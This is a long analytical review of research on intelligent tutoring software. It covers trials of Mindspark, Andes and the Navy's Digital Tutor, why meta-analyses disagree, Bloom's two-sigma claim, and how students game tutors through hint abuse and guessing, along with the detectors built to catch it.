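Mindspark's large effect makes more sense once we know what its students would otherwise have learned. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested it in Delhi in 2015–16 and published the results in 2019 as *Disrupting Education?* They held a lottery among 619 students, mostly in middle school, for free places at after-school centers. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, six days a week, split equally between the software and small-group work with a teaching assistant. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than lottery losers, counting all winners whether or not they attended.

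The typical sixth grader in the study was more than two years behind the official mathematics syllabus, which teachers followed anyway. The weakest third of the students who lost the lottery made almost no measurable progress over the same months. Mindspark gave each student problems at their own level and was compared with lessons that many students couldn't follow, whereas the American trials compared Cognitive Tutor with a working algebra course.

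The comparison favors the software in one respect, because lottery winners could get up to nine extra hours of teaching a week. The researchers' test also covered material from several grades, so it could detect students catching up on earlier work. Lottery winners showed no clear gain on the schools' own mathematics exams, which tested the syllabus for the student's grade. Moving from third-grade to fourth-grade arithmetic is useful progress, but it won't help a student much on a seventh-grade exam.

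Andes, a physics tutor that Kurt VanLehn and colleagues developed with the US Naval Academy, replaced only the pencil and paper students used for homework. The lectures, textbook and problems stayed the same. Students drew the vectors, defined the variables and wrote the equations themselves, in whatever order they liked, without a solution template to fill in. Andes marked each entry right or wrong and gave hints on request.

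*The Andes Physics Tutoring System* (VanLehn and colleagues, 2005) reports five years of results. On exams taken without the tutor, students whose instructors used Andes outscored students in other class sections by about 0.6 SD on a midterm that asked for worked solutions and about 0.25 SD on a broader multiple-choice final. Differences between instructors may account for part of the gain. Still, Andes students practiced nearly the same work that the exam required, unlike students who used the failed 1987–88 algebra tutor.

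### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The Digital Tutor trained adults for a technical job, and its results were far better than any in the school trials. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, paid for it. It aimed to give new recruits the skills of an experienced information technology technician in 16 weeks. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes the program and its tests. Fletcher and Morrison's organization, the Institute for Defense Analyses, ran most of the tests as an outside evaluator.

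The developers hired experts in both the subject and one-on-one tutoring, had them teach a class of recruits, and modeled the software on what they did. Recruits worked on the same systems that Navy ships use while the software tracked their actions. It asked them what they had tried and why it had or hadn't worked, but rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint. Recruits spent six hours a day with the software, then two hours in study hall with a Navy instructor.

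The main test took place in San Diego in March and April 2012, with three groups of 12 people. The first group had just finished the Digital Tutor course. The second were the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam and graduate from a 35-week classroom course. The third were working technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, chosen by their commanders as especially capable.

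For two and a half days, teams of three diagnosed and repaired faults on physical and virtual copies of shipboard networks, using their own notes and reference manuals. The problems came from a file of 20,000 requests for help that ships' technicians had sent to experts on shore. Three senior examiners agreed on a score of 0 to 5 for each repair, and counted a 4 or 5 as solved. They also recorded any harmful changes a team left in the system, which matter because technicians themselves cause about a fifth of the faults in such requests. Other exercises tested security, network design and written knowledge.

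| Measure | Digital Tutor graduates | Experienced technicians | Classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted (four teams together) | 140 | 100 | 87 |
| Problems solved | 104 (74%) | 52 (52%) | 33 (38%) |
| Harmful changes left, per problem attempted | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Unnecessary steps, per problem attempted | 0.48 | 1.13 | 1.40 |
| Network design, average score out of 5 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
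| Written knowledge test, about 350 points | 272 | 132 | 164 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 69% | 45% |

Fletcher and Morrison give the troubleshooting advantage over the experienced technicians as 4.19 SD. This isn't comparable to the gain in the RAND trial, which was nominally a twentieth as large, because each group had only four teams and the SD is that of team totals, which vary much less than individual students' scores. An earlier test, in November 2010, scored people individually. Twenty recruits who had completed seven weeks of the Digital Tutor beat 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course by 1.86 SD. That is still a very large difference, and the raw counts in the table are also impressive.

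The security exercise was the exception. The expert who was supposed to tutor that subject had been called away early in the project, and recruits learned much of the material from lectures. The gap between the Digital Tutor teams and the experienced technicians wasn't statistically significant. There were four teams in each group, but a 2009 test of the human-tutored class had the same result. This suggests that the recruits' advantage came from the tutoring, since they did no better than the classroom graduates on a subject they had mostly learned in a classroom.

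These results have several limitations. Recruits were not randomly assigned to the courses, although the groups had similar scores on the military's general aptitude test. The written test probably favored people fresh from a course over technicians who had specialized for years on a large ship. A commenter on the LessWrong post *DARPA Digital Tutor* worries that the developers knew how the Navy would test their students and taught to that test. This is less of a concern because the problems came from real requests, so training for them is training for the job. But success on those problems doesn't show how the recruits would handle a kind of system they had never seen.

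The program was also very intensive. Students spent six hours a day on it for 16 weeks, or about 480 hours, while the Maine students spent 14 hours a year on theirs. It was expensive to build, Navy instructors were on hand, and an outside expert often attended the last study hall of the week. So we can't credit the software alone, and a school that bought a tutoring program for an hour or two a week should not expect similar results.

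Two other military projects make the result easier to believe. Fletcher and Morrison cite assessments of Sherlock, an earlier tutor for Air Force electronics technicians, in which 20 to 25 hours of training improved performance on rare, difficult faults about as much as four years on the job. They also describe 97 mostly unemployed veterans who completed a version of the Digital Tutor for civilian work. Six months later, all but one of those who looked for technology jobs had found them, at a median salary of $73,000. There was no comparison group, but few of the veterans had worked in the field before.

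### What happened a year later

None of the results so far shows how much people could do months after they stopped using the tutor. The Maine students took their test near the end of the school year, the Delhi students at the end of the program, and the Navy recruits at graduation. The RAND trial tested students only at the end of the course. This is a serious gap because gains from educational programs often shrink once the program stops.

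The North Carolina trial of ASSISTments did follow students for longer. In *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2023) report randomly assigning 63 schools, 32 of them to ASSISTments. As in Maine, seventh-grade teachers had a practice year, 2018–19, and the researchers planned to measure the following year's students. But the schools closed in March 2020, and the state canceled its exam. Only 43% of the ASSISTments teachers kept using the program remotely, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*.

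The researchers gave an online readiness test in place of the canceled exam. What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025) reports no significant difference on that test. But when the state exam returned in spring 2021, at the end of eighth grade, students from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 SD higher, a statistically significant difference. About 21.5% of them reached the state's proficiency standard, compared with 15.8% of the control students.

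The trials don't show how much of the gain lasts for a year. Comparing North Carolina's 0.10 with Maine's 0.18 would suggest a little over half, but North Carolina had a different mix of students, a shortened program and no state exam at the end of it, so nobody knows how big its initial gain was. It may have been 0.10 from the start, with the substitute test too noisy to detect it.

The eighth-grade follow-up analysis covered 5,991 of the 9,073 students who had been in the schools in seventh grade. *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024), from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that helped pay for the trial, notes that the two groups lost the same proportion of students, about 34%, and still gives the program its top rating. Eighth-grade teachers were also free to use ASSISTments on their own, and the number of teachers using it nationwide was growing from 800 to 20,000 around that time.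 If teachers in the original ASSISTments schools were more likely to start using it, part of the lasting gain would come from continued use.

In the North Carolina trial, stronger students also seemed to gain more, though the result fell just short of statistical significance, whereas in Maine and the 24-state study weaker students gained more. I would not plan a program around either finding.

Even so, this is unusually good evidence. Feng, Huang and Collins, who reported the North Carolina results for the research organization WestEd, say they know of only a handful of studies with measurable effects on learning a year later. They could follow up because the state tests every eighth grader and keeps the scores. Follow-up is much harder for a company or university that has to find its former students and persuade them to take another exam.

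A year in school is also an easy test of whether a skill lasts. Eighth-grade mathematics uses seventh-grade mathematics, so these students kept practicing what they had learned, whichever program they had used. We can infer little from this result about whether people keep a skill they learn well and then stop using, and none of these trials measured that.

### The 5 percent problem

Many widely advertised effects of educational software describe only the students who used it a lot. Laurence Holt's main example in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) is a 2022 study of Khan Academy, the mathematics practice site. Khan's researchers reported an effect of 0.26 SD among the 4.7% of students who used the site for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week. If those students really gained 0.26 SD and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be about 0.01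 SD.

Even the 0.26 may be too high, since students who do the recommended practice are likely to be more motivated or to have more committed teachers. Holt lists similar figures for three other programs, DreamBox (0.20 SD), i-Ready (0.22) and IXL (0.14), also for students who followed the recommendations. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this selection bias, which is one reason the effects in large randomized trials look so small compared with those in advertisements.

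Holt considers several explanations for the low use. A study of DreamBox found that teachers' and schools' practices accounted for more of the variation in use than students' preferences did. The design of the software can also discourage the students who most need help from asking for it. In one classroom he describes, few students watched the videos explaining what they had got wrong, because the program counted a video as a hint and took points off.

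The programs that did well in trials mostly didn't leave use up to the student. The ASSISTments and Andes problems were the students' homework. Mindspark students went to a staffed center, although many still missed sessions. For the Navy recruits, using the tutor was their full-time job.

Not every tutor needed a lot of time. The Hechinger Report's *The value of one size fits all math homework* puts typical use of ASSISTments in North Carolina at 18 minutes a week. The typical student in that trial would not have met Khan Academy's standard for proper use, but the ASSISTments schools were still ahead a year later.

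The same ambiguity appears with newer software. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers could use Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, in 2025–26. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, but half solved at least two problems a week, the level of use associated with higher scores. That comparison wasn't randomized, so it can't show that two problems a week are enough. A trial could test this by randomly assigning students to different amounts of practice.

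## Why do reviews disagree about how much tutors help?

Reviews published between 2011 and 2025 put the average benefit of tutoring software anywhere from about zero to 0.76 SD. They disagree mainly because they averaged different kinds of studies. Short experiments with tests written by the researchers tend to find large gains, while year-long trials with standardized tests usually find 0.2 SD or less.

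Each of these reviews is a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to effect sizes and averages them. VanLehn (2011) reached the most favorable conclusion. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013) reached the least favorable, finding almost no benefit in school mathematics. In their 2014 review, they found a moderate benefit for college students.

Three other reviews fall in between. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, 2017) includes a broad meta-analysis that Ma and colleagues published in 2014. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) covers only comparisons with conventional teaching. The newest, *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers randomized experiments in American schools.

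| Review | Evidence pooled | Students | Compared with | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanLehn, 2011 | 54 comparisons from 28 studies | All ages, science and mathematics | No tutoring | 0.76 for tutors that check each step (human tutors: 0.79) |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013 | 31 samples | School mathematics | Ordinary classes | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Cooper and Steenbergen-Hu, 2014 | 39 studies | College | Any other teaching, or none | 0.32 to 0.37 |
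| Ma and colleagues, 2014 | 107 comparisons, 14,321 students | All ages | Any other teaching | 0.43 |
| Kulik and Fletcher, 2016 | 50 evaluations | All ages | Ordinary classes | 0.66 (median) |
| Leite and colleagues, 2025 | 18 randomized studies, 77 results | US schools | Ordinary classes | 0.27 |

### Who wrote the test

Kulik and Fletcher grouped the 50 evaluations they reviewed by type of test. The average effect was 0.73 SD in the 38 that used only a local test, one written for the course or the study, and 0.13 SD in the nine that used only a standardized test. Type of test predicted the results better than any other feature of the studies. But seven of the nine standardized-test evaluations were of Cognitive Tutor in school mathematics, so their low average could be due to the program or the subject instead of the test.

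Studies that gave both problem-solving and standardized tests are better evidence, because the program and the students are the same for both. For the 1993–94 Pittsburgh study of the algebra course, Kulik and Fletcher calculate a gain of 0.99 SD on the problem-solving tests and 0.36 SD on the standardized ones. Gains were also larger on the problem-solving tests in two later studies of a Cognitive Tutor pre-algebra course, at 0.71 against 0.18 SD in one and 0.28 against 0.13 SD in the other.

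Kulik and Fletcher attribute the difference to test alignment, meaning how closely a test matches what the program teaches. They excluded studies whose tests reused questions from the teaching materials, so their 0.73 doesn't come from students having seen the questions before. A standardized exam also covers material the program never taught, which makes the measured gain smaller. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.8 SD on the skills it teaches, those skills make up a quarter of the exam, and nothing else changes. The gain on the whole exam will be only a little over 0.2 SD.

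Kulik and Fletcher want evaluators to use both local and standardized tests. In their view, the tutors improved problem solving without harming the skills that standardized tests emphasize. That fairly describes what the students learned, but 0.73 SD still overstates a tutor's advantage over a class with partly different goals. The gap between local and standardized results also appears without software. Kulik and Fletcher cite an earlier review of mastery-learning programs that found effects of 0.57 SD on local tests and 0.29 SD on standardized ones.

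Other reviews of tutors mostly agree that effects are larger on researchers' tests than on standardized tests. Leite and colleagues found an effect of 0.48 SD on researchers' tests and 0.20 SD on standardized tests, although the 0.48 is imprecise. They note that Ma and colleagues found practically no difference (0.41 and 0.42). Ma's review mixed many study designs and comparison groups, which may have hidden a difference.

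### Fifteen studies of one program

Reviews of Cognitive Tutor have reached very different conclusions from overlapping evidence. In 1997 its developers reported an average gain of about 1 SD, while a 2009 review by Robert Slavin and colleagues found a gain of 0.12 SD. Kulik and Fletcher explain that the early reviewers counted only local tests and the later ones only standardized tests. The 15 studies of the program in their own review also give different answers depending on which results one counts.

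| Results counted | Median effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Local tests | 0.86 |
| All tests, averaged within each study | 0.35 |
| Standardized tests | 0.16 |
| Standardized tests, with both years of the RAND trial | 0.10 |

The first three figures are Kulik and Fletcher's, and the last includes a year of data they left out. They counted only the second year of the RAND trial (0.20 SD by their calculation) and excluded the first (−0.06) because the teachers were new to the course. Averaging the two years gives 0.07 for the trial and lowers the median for standardized tests from 0.16 to 0.10.

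They applied the same rule to a 1992 geometry study. Their main analysis includes the students of an experienced teacher, who gained 0.96 SD, but leaves out the students of two teachers new to the software, who ended up 0.23 SD behind the control group. This is reasonable if the question is how well a tutor can work. But a school deciding whether to buy one also needs to know the results under new teachers, because its own teachers will be new to the software.

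### What the control group was doing

VanLehn compared tutored students with untutored students, most of whom read a text and solved problems without feedback. An ordinary class usually offers more than that. In the college review, students with tutoring software scored 0.86 SD higher than students who got no instruction, but only 0.37 SD higher than students in conventional classes. Students with human tutors scored 0.25 SD higher than those with tutoring software.

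Ma found a similar ranking in a 2014 meta-analysis. Tutoring software beat teacher-led classes by 0.42 SD and textbooks or workbooks by 0.35 SD. It did about as well as small-group teaching (a difference of 0.05) and slightly worse than human tutors (−0.11), but neither difference was statistically significant.

Some experimenters set a harder test by giving the control group the tutor's own explanations, either as a text or in recordings of other students' sessions. Across six such reports, Kulik and Fletcher found an average advantage of only 0.18 SD for the tutor. All six tested tutors that work in very small steps, often through typed conversation. Much of these tutors' gain over an ordinary class may therefore come from good explanations, which a well-written text could also provide.

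Those control groups also explain why, in VanLehn's review, tutors giving help in these smaller steps raised scores by only 0.40 SD, while simpler tutors that check each ordinary step raised them by 0.76 SD. When Kulik and Fletcher counted only comparisons with conventional teaching, the two types did about equally well (0.63 and 0.60 SD).

### Short experiments and small samples

Longer programs have smaller effects. In school mathematics, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect of 0.26 SD in studies that lasted less than a school year and −0.01 SD in longer ones. Leite and colleagues found 0.45 SD for programs that lasted two weeks to three months and 0.11 SD for those that lasted more than six months, though neither of these two estimates is precise enough to rule out zero.

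Students may lose interest once the software is no longer new, and researchers can't supervise a year of lessons as closely as a week of them. After a week on an unfamiliar topic, students' scores also depend heavily on what they learned that week. A test at the end of a year of algebra reflects everything they have learned since elementary school as well, so scores vary more and the same amount of extra learning produces a smaller effect size.

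The timing of the test matters too. Half of the results that Leite and colleagues collected come from a single reading tutor, which teaches students to understand a text by using its structure and signal words. Its average effect was 0.75 SD right after the program and 0.34 SD at the end of the school year. Some of that drop may be forgetting, but the two averages also come from partly different tests and students.

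Small studies report larger effects than big ones. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.78 SD in studies with up to 80 students and 0.30 SD in those with more than 250. The small studies usually used local tests, and among studies with the same type of test, Kulik and Fletcher found no significant relationship between study size and effect. But only nine studies relied on standardized tests, so they could easily have missed a relationship in that group.

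Reviewers also have to decide how much weight to give each study. Kulik and Fletcher counted every study equally and found an average effect of 0.62 SD. Their largest evaluation had 9,840 students and their smallest had 24. The simplest way of weighting by sample size would have given the largest nearly 750 times as much influence as the smallest, and Cognitive Tutor would have dominated the result. Under a common compromise, which gives the largest study about five times the weight of the smallest, the average falls to 0.50 SD.

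### Unpublished results

Researchers and journals may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make the published average too high. Kulik and Fletcher found effects of 0.67 SD in published studies and 0.46 SD in unpublished ones. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found a wider gap, with 0.30 SD in journals and −0.01 SD elsewhere.

Publication bias doesn't explain all of that gap, because the reports outside journals include large government trials with standardized tests. They also include Carnegie Learning's own early reports, in which three of five comparisons favored the ordinary classes. Leite and colleagues found the reverse, with larger effects in dissertations (0.63 SD) than in journal articles (0.19 SD), although only seven results came from dissertations.

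Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper also used a statistical method that looks for a shortage of studies with poor results and fills in estimates for the missing ones. This lowered one of their averages from 0.09 to 0.03 SD. Publication bias probably inflates the averages in all of these reviews somewhat, but a correction of that size explains little of the gap between 0.09 and 0.66.

### Which studies each review admitted

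VanLehn left out every study of Cognitive Tutor because its students had a different textbook and lessons from the control group. Leaving them out helps isolate the software's effect, but it removed most of the large school trials. According to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, he also took only the largest effect from each study, while they averaged all the effects in each study. Cognitive Tutor accounts for 20 of the 31 samples behind their estimate.

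Kulik and Fletcher object that Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included programs that only mark final answers, which most specialists would not call intelligent tutors. They also point to three studies in which the groups' pretest scores differed by 0.76 to 1.09 SD. These criticisms are fair, but the choice of test explains more of the disagreement. Kulik and Fletcher's average effect for school mathematics is 0.40 SD across 18 studies, but only 0.10 SD in the eight that relied on standardized tests, which is close to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's average of 0.03 SD for such tests.

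Leite and colleagues had the strictest rules, but their evidence still has gaps. Only two of the 18 studies focused on high schools, and only five reported enough to show that dropout was unlikely to have biased the result. Their 0.27 SD estimate also combines 11 very different programs. The reading tutor averaged 0.47 SD, while ALEKS, a widely used mathematics program, averaged 0.01. MATHia's 0.54 comes from a single 2015 dissertation, a randomized test with a margin of error of more than 0.8 SD either way, which makes the estimate almost useless.

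### Bloom's two standard deviations

Many people expect far more from tutoring because of a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. In "The 2 Sigma Problem", Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. He challenged researchers to find something cheaper that worked nearly as well. Software developers took up the challenge, and in 2023 Sal Khan of Khan Academy titled a talk about an AI tutor "The Two Sigma Solution".

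*Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), by Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs, traces the claim to experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to three weeks of ordinary lessons, mastery learning or tutoring. They chose probability and cartography as the subjects because the students didn't know them. On the final test, the tutored students did score about 2 SD higher than those in ordinary lessons.

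But tutored students who scored below 80% on a quiz (90% in Burke's study) also received corrective feedback and took a second quiz, which added about an hour of instruction a week. The mastery-learning group had the same kind of quizzes and feedback in a class without tutors, and scored about 1.1 SD above the group that had ordinary lessons. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD of the tutored group's advantage for the tutors, who had special training and taught toward a narrow test on a new topic.

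Other studies of human tutoring have found much smaller effects. Von Hippel cites a 1982 review in which only one of 65 studies reached 2 SD, and a 2020 review in which none of 96 randomized studies did. The average effect in the 2020 review was 0.37 SD. An effect of 2 SD is also implausibly large for a broad test, since von Hippel estimates that it equals about five years of learning in middle and high school.

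If the lower figure for human tutors is right, software needs a smaller effect to match them. VanLehn's 0.79 SD for human tutors comes from only ten studies, one of them Anania's. Kulik and Fletcher conclude that software already does better than human tutors, because its median effect of 0.66 SD exceeds the typical 0.40 for tutoring by people. But most of their software studies used local tests, where the effects were larger than on standardized ones. The 1982 review found that human tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests and 0.27 on standardized ones, against Kulik and Fletcher's 0.73 and 0.13 for software. Human tutors are ahead on both kinds of test, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies.

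### What an ordinary school should expect

A school that uses a tutor for most of the year and judges it by a broad exam should expect an average gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 SD, or about 4 to 8 percentile points for a typical student. Leite and colleagues found gains of 0.11 SD for programs longer than six months, 0.16 for tests at the end of the school year and 0.20 for standardized tests. Kulik and Fletcher found 0.13 for standardized tests, which is in the same range. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found 0.03, which is a reason to lean toward the lower end.

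Individual programs will vary around that average, and some will do harm, as the geometry course in Baltimore County did. Even so, 0.1 to 0.2 SD is respectable for a school program, because a 2020 review that von Hippel cites found that most educational interventions raise scores by 0.1 SD or less.

The averages also provide some evidence about dependence on help. Students generally took these tests without the tutor, so the average effects would be negative if tutors usually left students less able to work alone than classmates who had never used one. But the average can be positive even if a minority relied on the hints and learned little. The reviews also pooled test scores, which don't show whether a student will attempt a hard problem when no hint is available, and few of the underlying studies measured that.

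## What happens when students game the tutor?

Students who game the tutor get through problems by exploiting its hints and feedback instead of thinking about the material, and they tend to do worse on tests taken without it. Weaker students game the tutor more, so it's hard to tell how much of their low scores comes from gaming. Attempts to stop gaming have had mixed results.

*Gaming the System*, Ryan Baker's look back at his own research, traces the first report of gaming to a 1973 paper on students working at teletype terminals. One high-school student called it "sleazing". That word was hard to use in a journal, so in 2003 Baker, then writing his thesis at Carnegie Mellon, held a contest for a better term. His colleague Desney Tan won with "gaming the system".

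### Finishing without learning

Some students request one hint after another without reading them, then copy the answer from the last, or "bottom-out", hint. Researchers call this hint abuse. Others guess systematically, typing 1, 2, 3, 4 or clicking every checkbox until the tutor accepts an answer. Neither habit breaks a rule, so researchers usually distinguish gaming from cheating.

Neither habit raises the tutor's estimate of the student's skill much. In the earlier worked example, the estimate leveled off at about 0.11 for a student who began every step by asking for a hint.

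A guesser does slightly better, because some first guesses are right. One correct guess would raise the tutor's estimate that she knows the skill from 0.11 to 0.43, and a wrong guess on the next problem would lower it to 0.18. To pass the 0.95 threshold, she would generally need three correct first guesses in a row. If one guess in five is right, that takes about 150 attempts on average. With two options per question, it takes about 14, unless the developers have set a higher guess rate for that skill.

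When a student games the tutor, it never records the skill as learned and keeps assigning more of the same problems. A patient student can still get through the course without learning the material, because many courses cap the number of problems in a section and then move the student on. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) describes two other ways such a student can advance: the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers move students forward so that they don't fall too far behind the class.

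Gaming may be one reason some sections in the RAND trial ended without mastery. An ordinary ASSISTments problem set doesn't use a skill estimate to decide when a student can move on, so she can guess until she gets the right answer.

### What observers saw in the classroom

The 2004 study compared gaming with other ways of not working. Seventy students, aged about 12 to 14, spent two class periods on a Cognitive Tutor lesson about scatterplots. An observer watched each student in a fixed order for 20 seconds at a time, using peripheral vision, and noted the first behavior that fit one of six categories. This produced 563 observations, or about eight per student.

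Students spent 3% of the time gaming the tutor and 11% chatting about other things. Observers saw 24% of the students game the tutor at least once. The lesson worked well on the whole, since the average score rose from 40% on the pre-test to 71% on the post-test.

But students who gamed more scored lower on the post-test, with a correlation of −0.38. Gaming accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores, slightly more than the pre-test did. The correlations for off-topic chat (−0.19) and staring into space (−0.08) were not statistically significant. When Baker and colleagues controlled for students' pre-test scores and general achievement, the correlation for gaming fell only to −0.34.

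They also compared the eight students who gamed most, each gaming more than 10% of the times they were observed, with students who had started with equally low scores but never gamed.

| Group | Students | Pre-test | Post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, pre-test of 17% or less | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

Frequent gamers gained 36 percentage points and the matched students gained 61. With only eight frequent gamers, the difference in post-test scores was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The grouping was also rough, because with about eight observations per student, one or two sightings could be enough to classify a student as a frequent gamer, and some of the 24 others probably gamed when they weren't being observed. Such misclassification would usually make the difference look smaller than it is.

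### How software detects gaming

In that study, each student was observed for less than three minutes in total. The tutor records every action, so researchers have built programs called detectors to find gaming in the logs.

Baker's group trained a detector of gaming by matching the tutor's logs to what observers had seen in class. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005) lists 26 features that the detector used for each action, including how long the action took, the student's recent errors and hint requests, and the tutor's estimate of whether the student knew the skill.

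The detector separated gaming students who still learned from those who didn't, although the two groups looked the same to human observers. Harmful gaming tended to occur on the steps the student found hardest. This makes sense, because a student loses little by rushing past a step she can already do.

The 2005 study used the same scatterplot lesson with 102 other students. Harmful gaming was again associated with lower post-test scores (a correlation of −0.33 after controlling for pre-test scores), while harmless gaming was not significantly related to them. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the researchers had trained the detector partly on data from these same students.

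Other detectors use fixed rules. In *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) used one that cuts the logs into 20-second clips and looks for 13 patterns. It counts an answer entered within five seconds as a guess, and three seconds or less per hint as a search for the bottom-out hint. In one pattern, a student enters a wrong answer and, within five seconds, tries it in a different box, where it is also wrong. In another, the student rushes through the hints and still enters two similar wrong answers.

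These rules were developed for Cognitive Tutor and also work in ASSISTments, whereas many detectors don't transfer from one tutor to another. Detectors can also become less accurate as a tutor's screens and log formats change. Levin, Baker and colleagues set out to measure this problem in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (2022). Vanacore and colleagues chose simple rules partly because studies had found that more complex models deteriorate faster. But rules based on speed will miss students who game slowly, and would probably miss a student who copies answers from a chatbot in another window.

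Vanacore and colleagues ran the detector on 402 seventh graders who used ASSISTments for nine half-hour sessions. It flagged 4.6% of the clips, close to the 3% that observers recorded in 2004. But it flagged 94% of the students at least once, compared with 24% in the earlier study. Nearly all students game occasionally if they are watched for long enough, but only about 9% of these students gamed in at least a tenth of their clips.

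### Links to later results

Gaming the tutor in class also predicts worse results beyond the lesson. Vanacore and colleagues cite studies that link it to lower state test scores and lower college enrollment. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, add that students who gamed more were less likely to go into science and engineering majors.

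The evidence on college enrollment is the least direct. The study that Vanacore and colleagues cite for it has "wheel spinning" (practicing a skill repeatedly without mastering it) in its title. This can happen to students who are trying hard, so the study may be better evidence about struggling than about gaming.

These links don't show that gaming in seventh grade keeps students out of college, because students who game a lot are often already behind in mathematics, which would itself lower their chances of going. The links are still useful for spotting students who need help, since a tutor's logs are available years before students apply to college.

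### Why do students do it?

The 2004 data didn't support boredom as the reason students gamed the tutor. Frequent gamers spent 15% of their time on other off-task behavior, and students who never gamed spent 14%. If boredom were the cause, the frequent gamers should also have chatted and daydreamed more.

Baker and colleagues suggested two explanations instead. A student might have performance goals, meaning she cares more about finishing problems or looking capable than about learning. Or she might have learned helplessness, taking early failures as proof that she is bad at mathematics and avoiding whatever looks difficult.

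The 2005 study tested the first idea with a questionnaire and found no relationship between performance goals and gaming. Students with those goals worked a little more slowly than the others and made fewer errors. Anxiety about using the tutor or computers was also unrelated to gaming. The anxiety result counts somewhat against the helplessness explanation, but the questionnaire didn't measure whether students thought they lacked ability. The finding that harmful gaming occurs on the hardest steps fits that explanation quite well.

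Students who gamed in the harmful way liked computers and the tutor less than others did, with correlations of about −0.2. The relationship is weak, explaining only about 4% of the variation in gaming, and causation could run in either direction. A student who dislikes the tutor may game to avoid working with it, or she may come to dislike a program that keeps marking her answers wrong.

*Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) set out a longer list of 13 hypotheses, including a wish for more control and a belief that the computer doesn't care whether anyone learns. Another was dislike of mathematics, which the 2024 data give some support. Students with stronger negative reactions to mathematics gamed more, though the most anxious ones gamed less. A low score on the previous state test predicted gaming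 much better than either.

Whether students game the tutor may depend more on the lesson's design than on their attitude. *Baker Choices in LE Space*, a project page from the Pittsburgh research center LearnLab, reports that differences between lessons predict gaming better than differences between students. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which lesson features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints explained up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics.

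This comparison probably overstates the lesson's influence relative to the student's, because researchers can describe a lesson feature such as a toolbar accurately but may have only one or two survey questions about a student's attitude. Students in the 2024 study all had the same set of 218 problems, yet some gamed far more than others.

But even there, the detector found no gaming on about three-quarters of the problems. Students gamed most on check-all-that-apply questions, and less when they had to type a number or an expression. Vanacore and colleagues also cite research in which students became confused or frustrated before they started gaming, and developers can fix a confusing question more easily than they can change a student's opinion of mathematics.

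Zhang and colleagues studied what students think while they game. Ten university students thought aloud while using a chemistry tutor, and the researchers divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each. They classified 39 clips, or a third, as gaming. Students used more words in those clips (105 on average, against 74 in the rest). They were also more likely to talk through information from the tutor (46% of clips against 24%) and less likely to state a plan (21% against 27%).

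One student read out a hint about a molecular weight of 32.04 grams, wondered where the number should go, and said "I'll just put 3204 here". He was paying attention to the hint and the answer box, but showed little sign of thinking about the chemistry. Zhang and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that gaming is "self-regulated non-learning", in which students manage their effort toward a goal other than learning.

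The study makes it hard to believe that students who game have simply disengaged. But part of the result follows from how the researchers defined their measures. They identified gaming by signs such as rapid hint requests and repeated errors, then counted how often students read hints aloud or remarked on mistakes. All ten participants were also paid adult volunteers, and most already knew some of the chemistry. A 12-year-old lost in a required algebra class may game the tutor for quite different reasons.

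### Attempts to stop it

Designers first tried to make gaming harder. They introduced several levels of hints partly because students had overused a feature that gave the answer. Some later lessons left out the bottom-out hint, which states the answer, or made students wait before asking for another hint.

Vanacore and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Murray and VanLehn added a ten-second delay and told students to ask for hints only when they needed them. Students used fewer hints, but their overall performance didn't change. Those who knew least may have done a little better, though the sample was too small to be sure. According to the 2008 paper, some students also found new ways to game the redesigned tutor.

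Asking students to stop doesn't work for long either. Baker writes that in real classrooms they typically start gaming again as soon as the teacher walks away. He recalls that students in a colleague's laboratory did stop when she told them to, so she saw no point in studying gaming.

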